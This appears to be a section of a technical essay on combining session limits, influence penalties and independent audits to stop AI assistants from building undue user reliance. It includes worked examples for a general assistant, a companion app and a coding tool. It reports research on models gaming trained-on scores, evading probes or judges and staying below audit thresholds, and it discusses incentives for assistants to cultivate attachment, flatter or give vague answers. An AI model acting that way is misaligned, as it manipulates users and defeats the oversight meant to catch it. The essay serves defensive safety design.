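A developer can gain from using both session limits and influence penalties, because a limit still works when the influence estimate is wrong, and a penalty still applies when a persuasive system needs only one session to influence someone. Engineers call this defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail together. It helps more when the safeguards fail for different reasons.

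Suppose a session limit and a penalty each fail to prevent harmful influence in 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, both fail in 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now suppose half of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause, which occurs in 5% of cases and defeats both. In the remaining 95%, each safeguard fails about 5.3% of the time for its own reasons, which brings its total back to 10%. The chance that both fail is then

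0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3%. A third safeguard with the same weakness would lower this only to 5.0%. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, prove the general point for AI auditors: adding more of the same kind never brings the risk below the shared part. Replacing the penalty with an independent safeguard that failed half the time would help just as much as adding that third one.

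Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause the beta factor. It is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), and higher when components share an environment, a design or maintenance staff. At 10%, the two safeguards would fail together in 1.8% of cases. But a session limit and a penalty in one product have the same users and owner, so a developer shouldn't assume a beta factor that low.

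### Evidence on shared failures

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards fail together when they screen an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions they should have blocked. Together, they let through 5.2% of the actions, about five times the rate expected if their misses were independent. A fixed set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

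A session limit resembles the fixed rules, and an influence estimate usually comes from a model much like the judges. Yang's results therefore favour, though only by analogy, combining a limit with a penalty over combining two penalties based on similar models. Yang didn't establish that the rules and judges were independent or test them against anyone trying to evade them. A safeguard with unusual weaknesses can also still be a poor one, as the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in areas they weren't written for.

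Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that such models often share prompts, evidence and training data, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites findings that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven AI safety methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three inexpensive training methods, including training on human ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. The two methods with the fewest weaknesses were expensive. A company that chooses safeguards by cost may therefore end up with several that fail together. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It relies more on argument than on experiment and covers training methods, not limits on a product.

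### Causes that can defeat both

Some users trust an assistant before their first session. A reset returns them only to that starting level, and a penalty on added influence doesn't apply to trust that the assistant didn't build. Both safeguards work as designed but leave these users exposed to bad advice. Barring the assistant from certain decisions would protect them.

Commercial pressure can weaken both safeguards at once, since each makes the product less engaging. After a bad quarter, the same executive might allow longer sessions and lower the penalty weight. Dung and Mai call the losses that come with safety a "safety tax" and count unwillingness to accept them among their seven conditions. Putting a different manager in charge of each setting helps little if both report to that executive, and a law or contract that fixes one setting would help more.

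The staff who oversee the assistant may also rely on it to summarize test results or maintain the code that counts sessions. If they stop checking its work, both safeguards can weaken without anyone noticing. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) add in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that relying on AI erodes the expertise people need to supervise it. Some staff should therefore regularly check the raw data and settings without AI help.

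Influence can also spread through other products and people. If five products built on one model each inform a different 2% of a person's decisions, each product can stay within its cap while the model informs 10%. A cap on a person's own use also doesn't cover influence that reaches her through someone else. For example, a driver who never opens the navigation app may take the motorway because her husband's app recommended it. If developers use people like her as a comparison group, they will underestimate the app's influence, because its effect on non-users makes them drive more like users. Developers could reduce this error by launching the app in some towns before others and comparing whole towns.

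### How each safeguard helps the other

An influence estimate requires knowing what people would do without advice. A structural limit can provide this baseline if it withholds advice at random. Suppose the navigation app stays silent on one trip in fifty but records the road it would have recommended. Drivers take the recommended road on 90% of ordinary trips (f) and 50% of silent trips (b). The earlier formula for ε, the share of behaviour that follows the advice, gives

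ε = (f − b) / (1 − b) = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

If they took that road on 87.5% of silent trips, ε would be only 0.2. These are the same values as for Buddy and Atlas, the two invented apps, but this time nobody had to send a wrong direction to get them.

The pauses have to be random, because drivers who choose when to go without directions will choose roads they know. With a million trips a month, developers could use the 20,000 silent ones to estimate the baseline to within about a percentage point. They would learn little about any one driver, who might have only one silent trip that month. The silent trips also cover only the app's usual advice, so developers would still need the app to give wrong directions occasionally.

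A session limit also lets the penalty work with a less accurate estimate. In the reliance model of *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, suppose training gives no credit for approval after a session of τ rounds. Extending the model to include both safeguards, the first cultivating message stops paying when

wφ ≥ α − c(1 − γ) / (γη(1 − γ^(τ−1)))

The penalty weight is still w, and the estimate's coverage is still φ. The table reuses the earlier values (γ = 0.95, α = 1, η = 0.01 and c = 0.1) and the example of an assistant that gives vague answers to reduce its penalty. Nobody has tested these figures on a trained system.

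| Session length | Smallest wφ that removes the motive to cultivate | wφ above which vague answers pay | Lowest coverage that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 1.34 | Any |
| 30 rounds | 0.32 | 1.23 | 26% |
| 60 rounds | 0.45 | 1.18 | 38% |
| No limit | 0.47 | 1.18 | 40% |

If coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, no single weight works without a session limit, but any weight from 1.07 to 1.23 works when sessions are limited to 30 rounds. The limit helps less as messages become more persuasive. With η at 0.1, a 30-round limit lowers the required wφ only from 0.95 to 0.93.

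The penalty covers influence within a session, such as hard pressure on one decision or flattery that users reward immediately, as long as developers apply it to each message right away.

### A separate audit measure

A fall in estimated influence may only mean that the model has learned to influence people in ways the estimate misses. To check, developers need a second estimate that they never use in training.

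In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) show how far a score used in training can diverge from a separate measure of quality. They trained small language models to raise the score from one reward model and tracked quality with two stronger ones. The separate measure stopped improving while the trained-on score kept rising, and it did not reflect between 41% and 66% of the final gain in that score. Developers often skip such separate checks or run them only at the end of training, according to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026).

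The second estimate has to differ enough from the first, because in Wong and colleagues' experiments, training against one judge also made similar judges less accurate. By contrast, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a probe fitted from scratch after training separated harmful from benign content about as well as before. Refitting may explain the difference, since a new probe can adjust to changes inside the model. For influence, the safest audit is a test of what people do, such as whether they follow harmless wrong advice and how they manage for a week without the assistant.

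Audit results can still affect training indirectly. If a company trains ten versions and releases the one with the best audit result, it has optimized against the audit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends keeping a final set of tests untouched when the regular ones have become part of development. Auditors could also give developers only a pass or fail and replace the tasks regularly, since any fixed set becomes less reliable with repeated use.

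Wang and colleagues also tried applying the better measure to a sample of replies during training. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of replies with mild penalties worked better than checking 2% with severe ones. Developers could similarly base part of the influence penalty on tests with people, but they would then need different tests for the audit.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence on three questions: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by an outside firm would therefore get a low grade if the firm used the company's own model to read logs that the company supplied.

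### Where the safeguards conflict

Short memory can hide slow growth in reliance. If a company erases conversations every night, its estimator can use only one session at a time. Suppose each day's session raises reliance by 0.5% of the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. No single session would stand out, but ε would reach 0.84 after a year if reliance didn't decay. The company can keep the assistant's memory short and have auditors track a group of consenting users through records that the assistant can't read, though this gives up some of the privacy that short memory protects.

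A cap can also make influence look small. If the navigation app gives directions on 2% of trips and the driver follows 80% of them, her overall ε is 0.016. A penalty based on that figure would be almost zero, even though she would follow most directions the app gave her. The estimate should cover only the trips with directions.

The penalty can lead a company to relax the limit. When estimated influence falls, a product team may argue that longer sessions are now safe. If the estimate fell because the model learned to influence users in ways the estimate misses, the company would be relaxing the limit when users most need it. Only the separate audit should count as evidence for relaxing a limit.

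### A general assistant with memory

This example uses an assistant that remembers its users and helps with everything from recipes to job offers. The figures are illustrative, and a developer would need to replace them with measured ones.

The company lets conversations run as long as users like but trains the assistant on stretches of 30 rounds, with no credit for approval that comes after a stretch ends. The assistant's memory is a file that users can read and edit, and it holds practical facts, such as allergies and current projects, but not emotional conversations. For decisions that are hard to reverse, such as surgery or a large loan, the assistant explains the options without recommending one. Code outside the model also picks 2% of harmless choices at random, and for these the assistant asks what the user would choose before making a suggestion.

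A separate model learns from the users' answers to predict how far each reply will move a user's choice compared with a plain answer. Suppose tests on volunteers show that the model registers between 50% and 90% of true influence. With 30-round stretches, any weight from 0.64 to 1.36 then discourages both cultivation and vagueness, and the company chooses 1. Because users may reward flattery at once, the company also penalizes each message immediately for any influence it adds. It gives no credit for reducing influence, because that credit would encourage vague answers.

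Every three months, an outside group audits 600 volunteers. It gives each one a harmless piece of wrong advice at an unannounced time and later asks them to spend a week without the assistant. If 20% follow the wrong advice, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The audit would detect a later rise to 30% but could miss a rise to 23%. The auditors also recruit extra volunteers from the heaviest users and report their results separately.

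The company decides before launch which results will make it tighten the safeguards:

| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated influence falls but the audit result doesn't | The estimate misses a new kind of influence | Stop training on the estimate and shorten training stretches to 15 rounds |
| At least 5 points more volunteers follow wrong advice than in the last audit | Reliance is growing despite both safeguards | Bar recommendations on more kinds of decision |
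| Volunteers cope worse without the assistant | They are losing skill or becoming dependent | Give hints before full answers |
| A new model builds reliance faster | The old settings are too weak | Recalculate both settings before release |

The 15-round stretches are the kind of reserve measure that Dung and Mai recommend keeping ready. In the model, they remove the motive to cultivate even if the penalty has no effect. They would not be enough if a new AI model had an η of 0.1. No penalty weight would work with 30-round stretches then either, unless coverage reached at least 76%, so the company would have to improve the estimate before release.

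To catch the first problem between audits, the company can compare the estimate with spot checks on people. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between the score used in training and the true score over recent replies. A fall in that correlation from near 1 toward 0 would be a warning. The company should select people for these checks at random, because Wang and colleagues found that random checks worked as well as the same number of targeted ones. They also saw early signs of models learning to stay just below the threshold that triggered a targeted check.

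Tighter limits and penalties take effect automatically, but loosening them requires approval from people who don't use the assistant or benefit from its revenue. This makes it harder for commercial pressure or staff reliance on the assistant to weaken both safeguards.

The company also plans how to withdraw features without cutting users off abruptly. New users get stricter settings immediately, while existing users get notice, several weeks of gradual change and a copy of their memory file. People who depend on the assistant for practical tasks first get hints and partial answers, so they can practise doing the tasks themselves before it stops helping. If the advice is dangerous, the company stops it at once.

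### A companion app

People use a companion app for the relationship, so they may be deeply loyal to it even if they rarely follow its advice. Warmth also seems to raise approval immediately, so scoring sessions separately does little to remove the incentive to build attachment. The company therefore has to rely more on limits. It could cap the persona's warmth score, require a gap between sessions and ban the app from pleading with users to stay.

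The penalty would apply to each message immediately. Its baseline would be a friendly but undemanding reply, because comparing messages with a cold reply would penalize ordinary kindness. Auditors could test loyalty by offering volunteers an equally good substitute, and they should also survey people who have left.

Random pauses are riskier here because an evening without the companion could hurt someone in distress. Only volunteers should be given pauses, and crisis help should remain available throughout. If the audit shows growing attachment, the company could gradually lengthen the gap between sessions. It might need to give users months of notice before withdrawing the companion altogether.

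### A coding tool

A coding tool has to remember large projects, so strict session limits would make it much less useful. Programmers often have good reasons to follow its suggestions, so a heavy penalty on influence could discourage good code. Automated tests also expose many of its mistakes. A light penalty might apply only when the tool proposes a change without the explanation a reviewer needs.

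The strictest limits belong on actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or releasing software. Yang's results support screening these with fixed rules as well as a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) also recommends letting the fixed rules overrule the judge, because a model can learn during training to satisfy a judge without achieving the real goal.

For the audit, the company could plant harmless errors in a copy of a project and count how many the reviewers catch. Programmers would also occasionally do tasks without the tool. If reviewers began to miss more errors, the company could require a second reviewer who hadn't used the tool. To plan for withdrawal, the company would mainly need to keep documentation good enough for the team, or another tool, to take over.

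### What remains uncovered

None of these designs undoes displacement, the harm that remains after influence ends. Barring the assistant from recommending irreversible choices makes this harm less likely but doesn't protect people who treat a list of options as a recommendation.

People also continue to lose skills when an AI has no motive to cause the loss. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. A week without the assistant can reveal such a loss, but pausing on 2% of choices gives people too little practice to prevent it.

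Changes in what people want are the hardest to detect. Suppose the driver used to prefer the coast road but followed the app onto the motorway on 60% of trips. After a year, she has come to like the motorway and takes it on 60% of silent trips too. Both f and b are now 0.6, so the random pauses give an estimated ε of 0, as if the app no longer influenced her. She may have discovered that she prefers the motorway, or the app may have changed her preference in a way she would once have rejected. A record of her preferences from before she used the app would show the change, but it couldn't settle which preference should count.
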